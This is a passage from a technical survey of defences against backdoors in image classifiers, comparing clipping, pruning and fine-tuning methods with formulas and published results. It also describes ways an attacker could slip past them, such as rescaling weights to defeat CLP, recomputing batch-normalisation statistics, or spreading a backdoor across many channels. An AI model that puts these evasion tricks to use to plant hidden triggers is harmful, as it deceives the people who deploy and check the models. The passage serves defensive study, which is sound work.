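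It makes more sense to spend the time on repeated runs. In a test of optimisation settings, a network with a blended trigger had an ASR of 4.91% after UNIT's default repair of 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. In the main experiment, another network with the same kind of backdoor had an ASR of 1.18% after the same repair. Using a learning rate of 0.01 in the first test lowered the ASR to 3.82% and raised accuracy from 91.41% to 92.14%, but with so much variation between networks, one comparison isn't enough to recommend the higher rate.

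### A checklist for the defender

1. Collect images of every class, as similar as possible to the training data. For UNIT, aim for about 2,500 on a task like CIFAR-10. With only a few hundred, use one bound per feature map.
2. Set aside a fifth of the images for validation and, if possible, a further set for a final test.
3. Measure the original network's accuracy on these images. If it is well below the accuracy the vendor reported, the images may be too different from the training data.
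4. Clip every layer. For activation functions with negative outputs, consider lower bounds as well.
5. Start with a permitted loss of 2 points, or less if the application can't tolerate a larger loss on new images.
6. Repeat the repair with different splits of the clean images. If accuracy varies widely between runs, collect more images.
7. Measure accuracy on the final test set, class by class, because a small average loss can conceal a large one in a single class.

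## Pruning neurons instead

Clipping can cover every neuron because a loose bound does little harm to neurons the backdoor doesn't use. Deleting a neuron is more drastic, so a pruning defence has to pick out the neurons that carry the backdoor. It scores each neuron and removes those with the most suspicious scores. Pruning methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

### Neurons that stay quiet on clean images

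Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, start from the idea that a backdoor occupies a network's spare capacity, in neurons that hardly respond to ordinary inputs. Their score for neuron $k$ is its average activation on the clean set $D$:

$$\bar{a}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} a_k(x).$$

The defender deletes neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the lowest-scoring, and measures clean accuracy after each deletion. At first nothing changes, because the least active neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next deletions remove neurons that only the trigger activates, so the attack success rate (ASR) falls. Eventually the defender starts deleting neurons that the network uses to classify clean inputs, and stops when accuracy drops.

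Liu and colleagues tested this on three backdoored networks and stopped pruning when accuracy had fallen by 4%. The ASR fell from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition network triggered by sunglasses, and from 77% to 13% for a network that recognises spoken digits. For a traffic-sign network triggered by a Post-it note, it fell only from 98% to 35%, although that attack counts any wrong label as a success. The method's final step, fine-tuning the pruned networks, brought the three rates to 0%, 2% and 29%.

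The backdoors failed only after the defender had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The score also misses any backdoor neuron that is active on clean images, however strongly the trigger activates it. Liu and colleagues recognised that a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron responds instead of on which neurons respond, because a ReLU's output has no upper limit.

### Neurons that small changes can switch on

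A neuron can output 0 on clean images but be close to activating. Suppose its weighted input is 2 and its constant is −2.5. The sum is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0. Increasing the weights by 40% and shrinking the constant by 40% changes the sum to 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3, so the neuron activates without any trigger.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, searched for changes of this kind that cause the most errors on clean images. For the same size of change, backdoored CIFAR-10 networks made more errors than a clean network, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) therefore treats sensitivity to such changes as a sign of the backdoor. It learns a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 for each neuron by solving

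$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss on the clean set, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and constants, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights or constant by that neuron's number. $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the changes within the limit $\epsilon$ that raise the loss most, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to these changes. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, a change can raise a neuron's weights to 1.4 times their original size if its mask is 1, but only to 0.4 times if its mask is 0. The optimisation therefore lowers the masks of neurons that cause errors when changed and aren't needed to classify clean images. ANP then deletes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

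With 500 clean images, ANP lowered the average attack success rate across six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and reduced clean accuracy by 1.47 percentage points. Against a blended trigger, it deleted 233 of the 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18. When Wu and Wang learned the masks without the damaging changes, no mask came close to zero, so ANP needs those changes to identify which neurons to prune. Sensitivity to them isn't specific to backdoors, though, because clean networks also have some sensitive neurons.

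### Channels with unusually large weights

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, or CLP, needs no images at all. Zheng and colleagues, who also defined trigger-activated change, reason that a channel can only react strongly to a small trigger if it can turn a small change in the picture into a large change in its output. The largest possible ratio between those two changes is the channel's Lipschitz constant. It is hard to calculate exactly, but for channel $k$ of layer $l$ the weights give an upper limit:

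$$\mathrm{Lip}\big(F_k^{(l)}\big) \leq \sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

The spectral norm $\sigma$ is the most by which a matrix of weights can stretch a vector. The product covers the earlier layers and is the same for every channel in layer $l$, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own norms. CLP deletes a channel if

$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big) > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)},$$

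where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer, and $u$ is the only setting.

With $u = 3$, CLP reduced the average ASR of seven CIFAR-10 attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy from 94.03% to 93.36%. It took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. It also worked when poisoned images made up only 5% or 1% of the training set, though a clean-label attack at 1% still succeeded 10.04% of the time. The table comparing poisoning rates appears to list them in reverse order, since its 1% row repeats figures from the main experiment, which used 10%.

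The norm is unreliable if an attacker edits the weights. Halving a ReLU channel's weights and bias, then doubling the next layer's weights for that channel, halves the channel's score without changing the network's output.

### Traces of the poisoned training data

In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues, who also developed CLP, propose two tests that compare distributions instead of weights. They found that in most neurons, the values entering the ReLU roughly follow a bell curve, with or without the trigger. In a backdoor neuron, the triggered images form a second hump.

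The entropy test looks for that hump. It rescales each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, estimates their density $p$, and calculates

$$h = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz.$$

At that variance, a bell curve has the highest possible entropy, about 1.42, and a second hump lowers it. The defender deletes neurons whose entropy is more than $u$ standard deviations below the average for their layer. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average ASR from 98.3% to 2.5% and left clean accuracy at 93.8%. But the second hump only appears if the defender runs poisoned images through the network, so the test requires the poisoned training set. That makes it useful to someone who trained a network on data from an untrusted source, but not to someone who downloaded the finished network.

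The batch-normalisation test works with a downloaded network, because the file already contains a trace of the training data. During training, each batch-normalisation layer collected the mean and standard deviation that it stores for each channel. If a tenth of the training images had the trigger, the stored numbers include the channel's response to it. The defender runs a few clean images through the network, measures the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the same channel, and compares them with the stored values $\tilde{\mu}_k$ and $\tilde{\sigma}_k$:

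$$D_k = \log\frac{\tilde{\sigma}_k}{\sigma_k} + \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \tilde{\mu}_k)^2}{2\tilde{\sigma}_k^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

$D_k$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves. It is zero if they match and grows the more they differ. The test deletes channels whose $D_k$ is more than $u$ standard deviations above their layer's average.

The earlier four-neuron example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a channel's values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on clean images, and a mean of 3.0 with the same standard deviation when the trigger is present. If 10% of the training images had the trigger, the stored mean is 1.2 and the stored standard deviation is 0.67, so $D_k$ is 0.45. If only 1% had it, the stored values are 1.02 and 0.36, and $D_k$ falls to 0.03, which is low enough that the channel could easily be mistaken for a normal one.

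The uniform clipping rule and the batch-normalisation test both use a mean and a standard deviation measured on clean data. Clipping uses them to set a ceiling for every neuron, suspicious or not. The batch-normalisation test compares them with a second set of numbers, which contains some information about what the network saw in training, and deletes only the outlying channels. Clipping would keep those channels and trim their highest values. A repair could in principle combine the two by using $D_k$ to decide where to clip most tightly.

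With $u = 3$ and 500 clean images, the test reduced the average ASR of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks from 98.3% to 3.2% and clean accuracy from 94.3% to 93.9%, in 0.39 seconds. Ten images were enough against the BadNets patch, a blended trigger and a clean-label attack, because the test estimates only two numbers per channel and uses every position in the feature map to do so. The reflection attack was harder to remove. It required more clean images, and on Tiny ImageNet it still succeeded 23.79% of the time after the repair, compared with at most 1.6% for the other six attacks.

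The trace can also be weaker than the poisoning rate suggests, because the stored numbers average over every position in a feature map. In the first layer, a 3-by-3 patch can affect at most 25 of the 1,024 values that a 3-by-3 filter produces. The test doesn't work if the network has no batch normalisation, or if an attacker recalculates the stored numbers on clean images before releasing the file. Clean images from a different source could also cause a mismatch, although comparing channels within a layer should cancel some of it.

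### Unlearning and recovering

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) presents RNP, a method that finds backdoor neurons by first damaging the network.

1. Change the weights by gradient ascent, so that the error on the clean images rises, until the network does no better than guessing.
2. Freeze the damaged weights and give each filter a mask, starting at 1. Adjust the masks by gradient descent to reduce the error on the same images, keeping each between 0 and 1.
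3. Return to the original network and delete the filters with the lowest masks, until the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable.

A filter's score is therefore its final mask value. Unlearning on clean images mainly destroys ordinary features and leaves the backdoor largely intact, so the damaged network tends to assign every clean image to the target class. This reveals the target class, which some other repair methods require. Turning down the filters that favour that class is then an easy way to reduce the error, which would explain their low masks. The masks can't just reverse the damage, because unlearning changes individual weights and a mask can only scale a whole filter.

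With 500 clean images, RNP reduced the average attack success rate of 12 CIFAR-10 attacks from 96.34% to 5.03%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. It deleted between 28 and 155 neurons per network. When Li and colleagues skipped the unlearning step, the attack success rate didn't fall.

More clean data sometimes made RNP worse. With 5,000 images instead of 500, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% on networks with input-specific and clean-label backdoors. An accuracy limit should have prevented that, so this experiment presumably used a fixed cut-off. Li and colleagues also report problems when no more than 1% of the training images are poisoned, and on small networks such as EfficientNet, where removing the backdoor reduced accuracy too much.

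### The cost of deleting a hybrid neuron

Pruning methods use all of these scores to decide whether to keep or delete a neuron, and for a hybrid neuron both choices can be bad. Suppose one responds to the dark digits on speed-limit signs and also to the attacker's yellow square. It adds its activation directly to the logit for "speed limit", the target class. The activation is 4 on a clean speed-limit sign and 12 on a stop sign with the trigger. The other neurons contribute logits of 3 for "speed limit" and 5 for "warning" on the speed-limit sign, and 2 for "speed limit" and 8 for "stop" on the stop sign.

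| Treatment of the neuron | Clean speed-limit sign | Stop sign with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | "Speed limit" 7, "warning" 5: correct | "Speed limit" 14, "stop" 8: attack succeeds |
| Delete | "Speed limit" 3, "warning" 5: wrong | "Speed limit" 2, "stop" 8: correct |
| Clip at 4 | "Speed limit" 7, "warning" 5: correct | "Speed limit" 6, "stop" 8: correct |

Clipping works better here only because classifying clean signs never requires the neuron's activation to exceed 4. With a bound of 7, the attack would still succeed.

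The clearest sign of this dilemma in a real network comes from the test described earlier. When Cheng and colleagues applied RNP to a reflection backdoor, clean accuracy fell along with the ASR. UNIT largely suppressed the same backdoor and kept clean accuracy at 91.44%.

They describe RNP's first stage as training on randomly shuffled labels, whereas Li and colleagues maximise the error on the correct labels and found that teaching the network wrong labels worked notably worse. If they tested it that way, their results understate what RNP can do. Li and colleagues tested RNP on 12 attacks, which didn't include reflections. The networks lost little accuracy in those tests, which suggests that they either had few hybrid neurons or had other neurons that could take over the hybrid neurons' ordinary work.

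### Setting the cut-off

Every pruning method needs a point at which to stop deleting.

| Method | What the defender sets | Published setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Permitted loss of clean accuracy | 4% for pruning alone |
| ANP | Lowest mask to keep | 0.2 |
| CLP | Standard deviations above the layer's average | 3 on CIFAR-10, 5 on Tiny ImageNet |
| Entropy and batch-normalisation tests | Standard deviations from the layer's average | 3 on CIFAR-10, 4 on Tiny ImageNet |
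| RNP | Permitted loss of clean accuracy | Varies by network |

A fixed share of neurons is a poor cut-off. ANP had to delete about 5% of the neurons in a ResNet-18 to stop a BadNets attack, but deleting more than 5% in a MobileNet-V2, a much smaller network, sharply reduced its accuracy. A cut-off based on mask values transferred better between networks. Any value between 0.2 and 0.5 worked on all four architectures that Wu and Wang tried, although MobileNet-V2 needed a smaller $\epsilon$.

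For CLP, a $u$ of 3 or 4 worked on most architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. Backdoor channels also raise the average and standard deviation of their layer's scores, which makes them stand out less. If $k$ of a layer's $n$ channels share one high score and the rest share one low score, the high ones lie $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$ standard deviations above the average. In a layer of 64 channels, six backdoor channels would lie 3.1 standard deviations above the average, so a cut-off of 3 would delete them all, but seven would lie only 2.9 above it and would all be kept. A backdoor spread over many channels could therefore escape both CLP and the batch-normalisation test.

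Clean accuracy is the only measurement always available to a defender without triggered images, but it can mislead. Wu and Wang varied the strength of ANP's search for damaging changes in tests against a blended trigger. In the table, a step is one round of this search before each mask update.

| Limit $\epsilon$ | Search steps | Neurons deleted | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
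| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 93.62 | 65.19 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 92.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 93.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 94.28 | 31.34 |

The setting with the best clean accuracy is in the last row, and it leaves nearly a third of the attacks working. It also deleted the most neurons, so a defender can't reliably judge whether the backdoor is gone from either clean accuracy or the number of deletions.

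Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack. The defender could plant a backdoor in a copy of the network, try several settings and apply the best one to the original. A value of $\alpha$ that worked against BadNets also worked against the blended trigger. But BadNets is easy to tune for, and any $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.6 was acceptable in Wu and Wang's tests on it. When Cheng and colleagues varied the settings of ANP and Fine-Pruning on a network with a clean-label backdoor, small changes had large effects. A defender should therefore test settings against several kinds of trigger and choose one that stops them all.

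With the methods that rank neurons, the defender can instead decide in advance how much accuracy to give up and delete neurons until accuracy has dropped by that amount. This works if the ranking puts the backdoor neurons first. In the *Fine-Pruning* experiments, accuracy stayed close to its original level even after the attacks had failed, so a defender who kept pruning until accuracy fell would have disabled the backdoor without noticing when it happened.

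### When pruning is the better choice

Pruning is the obvious choice for a defender with no clean images, because CLP needs only the weights. But that defender can't measure the pruned network's accuracy, and so wouldn't know if the architecture needed a different $u$. As few as ten trusted images would be enough for the batch-normalisation test, but would give only a very rough check on accuracy.

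Pruning is also simpler to deploy than clipping. A clipped network needs an extra operation after each layer, which the software or chip that runs the network may not support. A pruned network is an ordinary network with some weights set to zero, so it runs on the same code as the original. Pruning also erases the original values of those weights from the file, so nobody can restore the backdoor by removing a set of bounds, as they could with a clipped network.

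A defender who wants a smaller network can remove the pruned channels entirely. ANP keeps each pruned neuron's constant term to protect accuracy, but the defender can fold that term into the next layer. The savings are usually small, since ANP pruned about 5% of the neurons in the blended-trigger test and RNP at most about 3%. Fine-Pruning removes far more, but only from one layer.

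## Fine-tuning the weights instead

Unlike pruning, fine-tuning doesn't require the defender to work out which neurons carry the backdoor, because it can change every weight a little. However, fine-tuning alone often leaves the backdoor working.

### Why clean images barely affect the backdoor

Gradient descent moves a weight only if the move reduces the loss on the training images. Take the weight $w_{ck}$ that connects neuron $k$ of the last hidden layer to the logit of class $c$. On one image, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

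$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial w_{ck}} = (p_c - y_c)\,a_k,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If only the trigger activates the neuron, $a_k$ is zero on every clean image, and so is the gradient. A hybrid neuron does produce a gradient, but usually a tiny one, because the network already classifies the clean images confidently. Suppose such a neuron outputs 3 on a clean stop sign, and the network gives the target class, "speed limit", a probability of 0.001. The gradient is then 0.003. At a learning rate of 0.01, lowering the weight by 0.3 would take about 10,000 steps of this size.

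Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the images. But with a typical decay of 0.0005 and the same learning rate, 1,000 steps shrink a weight by only about 0.5%.

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger, using 100 passes through 5% of the training data (2,500 images). The attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The gradients in the last convolutional layer were very small, and they were no larger for the neurons whose activations the trigger changed most than for the rest, so the weights that mattered most to the backdoor hardly moved.

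Across ten attacks, fine-tuning reduced the average attack success rate from 95.71% to 38.81%, but few individual results were close to that average. The rates for the BadNets patch and WaNet fell below 2%, while a low-frequency pattern and an input-specific trigger called SSBA still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning removed BadNets, blended and SSBA backdoors when at least 10% of the training images were poisoned, but generally failed at 5% or less. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate of four attacks only from 89.94% to 74.36%. Fine-tuning just the last layer left it at 90.91%.

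Their plots of the last hidden layer suggest a reason. With 10% poisoning, images with the blended trigger form a separate group, and the last layer can learn to treat that group differently. With 1%, they overlap with real images of the target class, so the last layer can't reject the triggered images without also rejecting real ones. Attackers also have reason to prefer low rates because a few altered images are harder to notice.

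At 10% poisoning, fine-tuning removed the blended trigger in one study but barely weakened it in the other. The studies used different versions of ResNet-18, and the outcome may depend on details like this, so a high poisoning rate doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will work.

### Training against an imitation of the trigger

Images that activate the backdoor would supply the missing gradient. The defender doesn't have the trigger but can search for a pattern with the same effect. For each class $c$, Neural Cleanse looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $u$ that solve

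$$\min_{m,\,u}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CE}\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot u),\, c\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term is low when the pattern makes the network classify clean images as class $c$, and the second keeps the mask small. A class that needs a much smaller mask than the others is probably the target. Neural Cleanse then stamps the recovered pattern on clean images and fine-tunes the network to classify them correctly.

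Neural Cleanse works best if the real trigger is a small patch. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets attack to 0.90%, though clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 57.22%. Against four attacks that alter the whole image, including WaNet and SSBA, ASR and clean accuracy barely changed, presumably because no class had a suspiciously small mask. The average ASR over all ten attacks was 63.38%.

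Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, or I-BAU, doesn't need to identify the target class. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner search finds the one perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that causes the most errors when added to all the clean images. The outer step trains the network to classify the images correctly despite it. Like a fixed trigger, the perturbation is the same for every image. "Implicit" refers to how I-BAU calculates the gradient, which takes into account that the worst perturbation changes as the weights change.

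I-BAU reduced the average ASR to 5.73% in the same tests, but it also lowered average clean accuracy from 91.24% to 88.19%. Part of the accuracy loss may come from training against perturbations unrelated to the backdoor.

### Imitating the trigger inside the network

Iwahana and colleagues imitate the trigger's effect on the last hidden layer instead of the trigger itself. They use the stand-in for the trigger-activated change described earlier, the smallest change to that layer that moves every clean image into a given class. If $a_i$ holds the layer's activations for clean image $i$, the change $s_k$ for class $k$ solves

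$$\min_{s_k}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_k\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(a_i + s_k)\geq 0 \;\text{ for every image } i \text{ and every class } j\neq k.$$

With 2,500 images and ten classes, that makes 22,500 conditions for each $k$. But for each rival class $j$, only the image hardest to move matters, so nine conditions are enough. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a poor local solution, as the pixel search in Neural Cleanse can.

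The target class should need an unusually small change, because training on poisoned images brings its decision boundary closer to the other classes. Iwahana and colleagues score each class by how many standard deviations the length of its $s_k$ is from the average. In six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, while the lowest score in a clean network was −1.48. They set the threshold at −2 for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs and at −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where a clean network's lowest score was −2.45. The threshold has to depend on the number of classes. With ten classes, no score can fall below −3, so a threshold of −3.5 would never flag a CIFAR-10 network.

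The defender then fine-tunes the network with the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(h(a_i),y_i\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(a_i+s_t),y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $h$ is the last layer followed by the softmax, and $s_t$ is the change for the suspected target class. The second term teaches the network to keep the correct label even when its activations shift as the trigger would shift them. Since $s_t$ stays fixed during fine-tuning, the network could also reduce this term by making its ordinary activations larger, which would make the shift relatively small.

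With 5% of the training data, the method lowered the average ASR of six CIFAR-10 attacks from 99.71% to 2.43% and clean accuracy from 93.73% to 92.24%. BadNets was the hardest to remove, and its ASR rose with the amount of clean data, from 3.53% with 1% to 10.88% with 5% and 14.18% with 10%. On traffic signs, 1% of the data was too little to preserve accuracy, which fell from 94.23% to 70.17%.

Identifying the target class helps, but the method can work without it. When the researchers used the change for a randomly chosen class at each step, the average CIFAR-10 ASR was 4.73% and accuracy was 90.62%. A defender who isn't sure about the threshold could accept the weaker result.

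### Copying a teacher or forcing the network to forget

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the backdoored network, a teacher and a student. The defender fine-tunes the teacher on the clean set, then trains the student on the same images, starting from the original backdoored weights. The student's training adds a penalty when its attention maps differ from the teacher's. An attention map combines a layer's channels into a single map of where the layer responds most strongly. The penalty pushes the student's inner layers to change even when the student already labels an image correctly.

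However, the teacher has been through only ordinary fine-tuning, so it may still have the backdoor. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, NAD reduced the average ASR to 23.69% with 91.49% clean accuracy, while fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR to 38.81%. NAD did worst on the three attacks that had best survived ordinary fine-tuning. The low-frequency pattern still succeeded 75.47% of the time, SSBA 70.77% and the blended trigger 55.04%.

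In SEAM, short for selective amnesia, the defender first fine-tunes the network on clean images with random labels until it forgets its ordinary task and, ideally, the backdoor. The random labels produce large gradients because the network gets most of them wrong. A second round with correct labels then restores the ordinary task and contains nothing that would teach the backdoor again.

The first round has to damage the backdoor as well as the ordinary task, and clean accuracy doesn't measure damage to the backdoor. The pruning method RNP also begins by damaging the network, but it does so in a different way and relies on the backdoor surviving.

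### Pushing the weights away from their old values

FT-SAM, which Zhu and colleagues propose, replaces ordinary fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation. This technique looks for weights that still work well after small changes. Its objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\leq\rho}\; L(w+\epsilon),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the clean set, $\epsilon$ is a change to the weights, and $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Dividing by $T_w$ measures each change relative to the size of the weight, so large weights can change more. If two weights of 4 and 1 have equal gradients, FT-SAM's approximate solution changes the first 16 times as much as the second.

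FT-SAM is deliberately biased towards large weights because Zhu and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues with CLP, observed that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have larger weights. At each step, FT-SAM temporarily changes the weights in the way that most increases the loss, calculates the gradient at the changed weights, and applies that gradient to the original ones. The changed network makes more errors on clean images, so its gradient is no longer tiny. The gradient was largest for the neurons most involved in the backdoor. ANP searches for similar damaging changes but uses them to decide which neurons to delete.

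With 2,500 clean images, FT-SAM lowered the average ASR of the ten attacks to 2.47% and kept 92.10% clean accuracy. The blended trigger's ASR was 4.91%, compared with 82.22% after ordinary fine-tuning. Iwahana and colleagues tested FT-SAM on six attacks and confirmed the result on CIFAR-10, with an average ASR of 2.02%. On German traffic signs, however, the average was 34.09%, and a BadNets attack still succeeded every time. The researchers used BackdoorBench's settings without adjusting them for traffic signs, which may explain part of the difference.

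Feature Shift Tuning (FST) focuses on the last layer. Min and colleagues first gave that layer new random weights and fine-tuned the whole network, which reduced the average ASR at low poisoning rates to 52.60%. Freezing the random last layer and training only the earlier layers reduced it to 15.11%, because those layers then had to produce different features. But clean accuracy fell to 91.81%, nearly 3 points below the original.

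FST also starts from a random last layer but trains the whole network, with a penalty that keeps the last layer from returning to its old weights:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\theta,w}(x_i),y_i\big) + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\mathrm{ori}}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_2 = \lVert w^{\mathrm{ori}}\rVert_2.$$

Here $w$ stands for the last layer's weights, $w^{\mathrm{ori}}$ for their original values and $\theta$ for all the other weights. Because the constraint fixes the length of $w$, the penalty depends only on the angle between the new and old weights. It is highest when they point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. Without the constraint, the optimisation could reduce the loss indefinitely by making $w$ longer in the direction opposite to $w^{\mathrm{ori}}$.

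Min and colleagues report that FST works consistently across attacks, needs only ten passes through the data and works with as few as 50 clean images. Iwahana and colleagues had less success, although they used the original paper's value of $\alpha$. On CIFAR-10, FST reduced WaNet's success rate to 2.23%, but BadNets, using a small picture of a sunflower as its trigger, still succeeded 100% of the time. The average success rate over the six attacks was 39.93%, with 93.44% clean accuracy.

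D3 applies the same idea to the weights in general, moving the network away from its original weights under a constraint intended to preserve its performance on clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which D3 reduced the ASR of an input-specific attack on CIFAR-100 to 0.05% and raised average clean accuracy by 0.72 points, although some classes became much less accurate. Moving far from the original weights doesn't by itself guarantee that the backdoor is removed, because two networks with very different weights can behave identically.

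### Editing an adapter

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a matrix $\Delta W = BA$ to a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ has the same number of rows. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, while its adapter has 8,192 if $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows.

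To find the target class, the defender first trains one such adapter towards each class. Arazzi and Nocera expect the target class to need an unusually small adapter that closely matches the existing weights, because the network has already learned a shortcut to that class. With 20% of the training images poisoned, the method identified the correct class in 86.7% of cases across four datasets and four architectures.

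The repair resembles Neural Cleanse. The defender searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign clean images to the suspected class, stamps it on clean images, and trains the adapter to restore their correct labels. If the search finds only a large, diffuse pattern, the defender instead briefly fine-tunes on clean images. This fine-tuning may have succeeded partly because the poisoning rate was high, since Min and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning generally fails when the rate is low.

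When the method identified the right class, the average ASR after repair was 19.9% and the median was 9.7%. Repair removed most of the backdoor from most networks, but a few kept nearly all of it. For example, WaNet still succeeded 92% of the time on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy averaged 78.2% over the four datasets.

Even these results are optimistic, because Arazzi and Nocera selected repairs in two ways that a real defender can't without the trigger. During each repair, they saved several versions of the network and kept the one with the lowest ASR among those that had lost no more than 5 points of clean accuracy. When they weren't sure of the target class, they ran a repair for each candidate class and kept the one that stopped the attack.

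The method is more convincing as a cautious way to handle networks that may be clean. It left 36 of 48 clean networks unchanged, and the other 12 lost 2.7 points of accuracy on average. NAD and I-BAU reduced the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 networks by between 20 and 31 points on average. Both caused far smaller losses on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, so the accuracy loss from these two methods seems to depend heavily on their settings.

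### Clipping first, then fine-tuning

PAD-FT combines clipping with fine-tuning. After learning clipping bounds from filtered training images, as described earlier, Xu and colleagues fine-tune only the last layer of the clipped network. The fine-tuning loss has two equally weighted terms, one rewarding correct labels and the other rewarding the same answer after an image is flipped or its brightness or contrast is changed.

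On CIFAR-10, with three attacks at two poisoning rates, clipping left an average ASR of 18.65%, and fine-tuning the last layer lowered it to 8.07%. Fine-tuning hardly changed average clean accuracy, which was 84.7% before and 84.2% after. Both figures are about 8 points below the original networks' accuracy, so fine-tuning didn't recover the accuracy lost to clipping.

On CIFAR-100, clipping had already reduced every ASR below 1% before the second step, fine-tuning, lowered average clean accuracy from 64.6% to 58.1%. The filtered set contains 25 images per class for CIFAR-100, compared with 250 for CIFAR-10, and the last layer has ten times as many weights to fit.

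The lowest poisoning rate in these tests was 5%. Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the last layer achieved nothing at 1%, so a defender at that rate would depend almost entirely on the clipping step. Someone who has only the finished network, and so can't filter its training data, could use the same two steps with a trusted clean set.

### Data, computing time and settings

Most of these methods used about as many clean images on CIFAR-10 as UNIT did. The table shows what else they require.

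| Method | Clean images | Main computation | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 2,500 | A trigger search for each class, then fine-tuning | Penalty on the mask, cut-off for a suspiciously small one |
| I-BAU | 2,500 | Repeated perturbation searches during fine-tuning | Largest perturbation |
| NAD | 2,500 | Fine-tuning twice, for teacher and student | Weight of the attention penalty |
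| FT-SAM | 2,500 | Two gradient calculations per step | Largest weight change $\rho$ |
| FST | 2,500, reportedly as few as 50 | 10 passes | $\alpha$, from 0.001 to 0.2 by dataset |
| Reconstructed activation changes | 2,500 | One small optimisation per class, then 50 passes | Threshold, and $\beta$ from 0.1 to 2 by dataset |
| LoRA adapter | 2,000 | An adapter for each class, a trigger search, then 10 to 25 passes | Adapter size, largest mask that counts as compact |
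| PAD-FT | 2,500, filtered | Learning the bounds, then fine-tuning the last layer | Number of filtered images, balance of the two loss terms |

Computing time is rarely an obstacle to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for 50 passes through 2,500 images processes 125,000 images, whereas training a CIFAR-10 network for 100 passes processes 5 million. LoRA saves memory more than time, and repairs that change the whole network use 2.3 to 8.4 times as much memory as LoRA does.

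The settings are harder for a defender to choose, because researchers can choose them by looking at the ASR, which a defender can't measure. Iwahana and colleagues, for instance, raised $\beta$ to 2 on traffic signs because some attacks survived lower values. A defender would see only a slight drop in clean accuracy. For UNIT, the main setting is the permitted loss of accuracy, which a defender can at least measure.

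### When to change the weights

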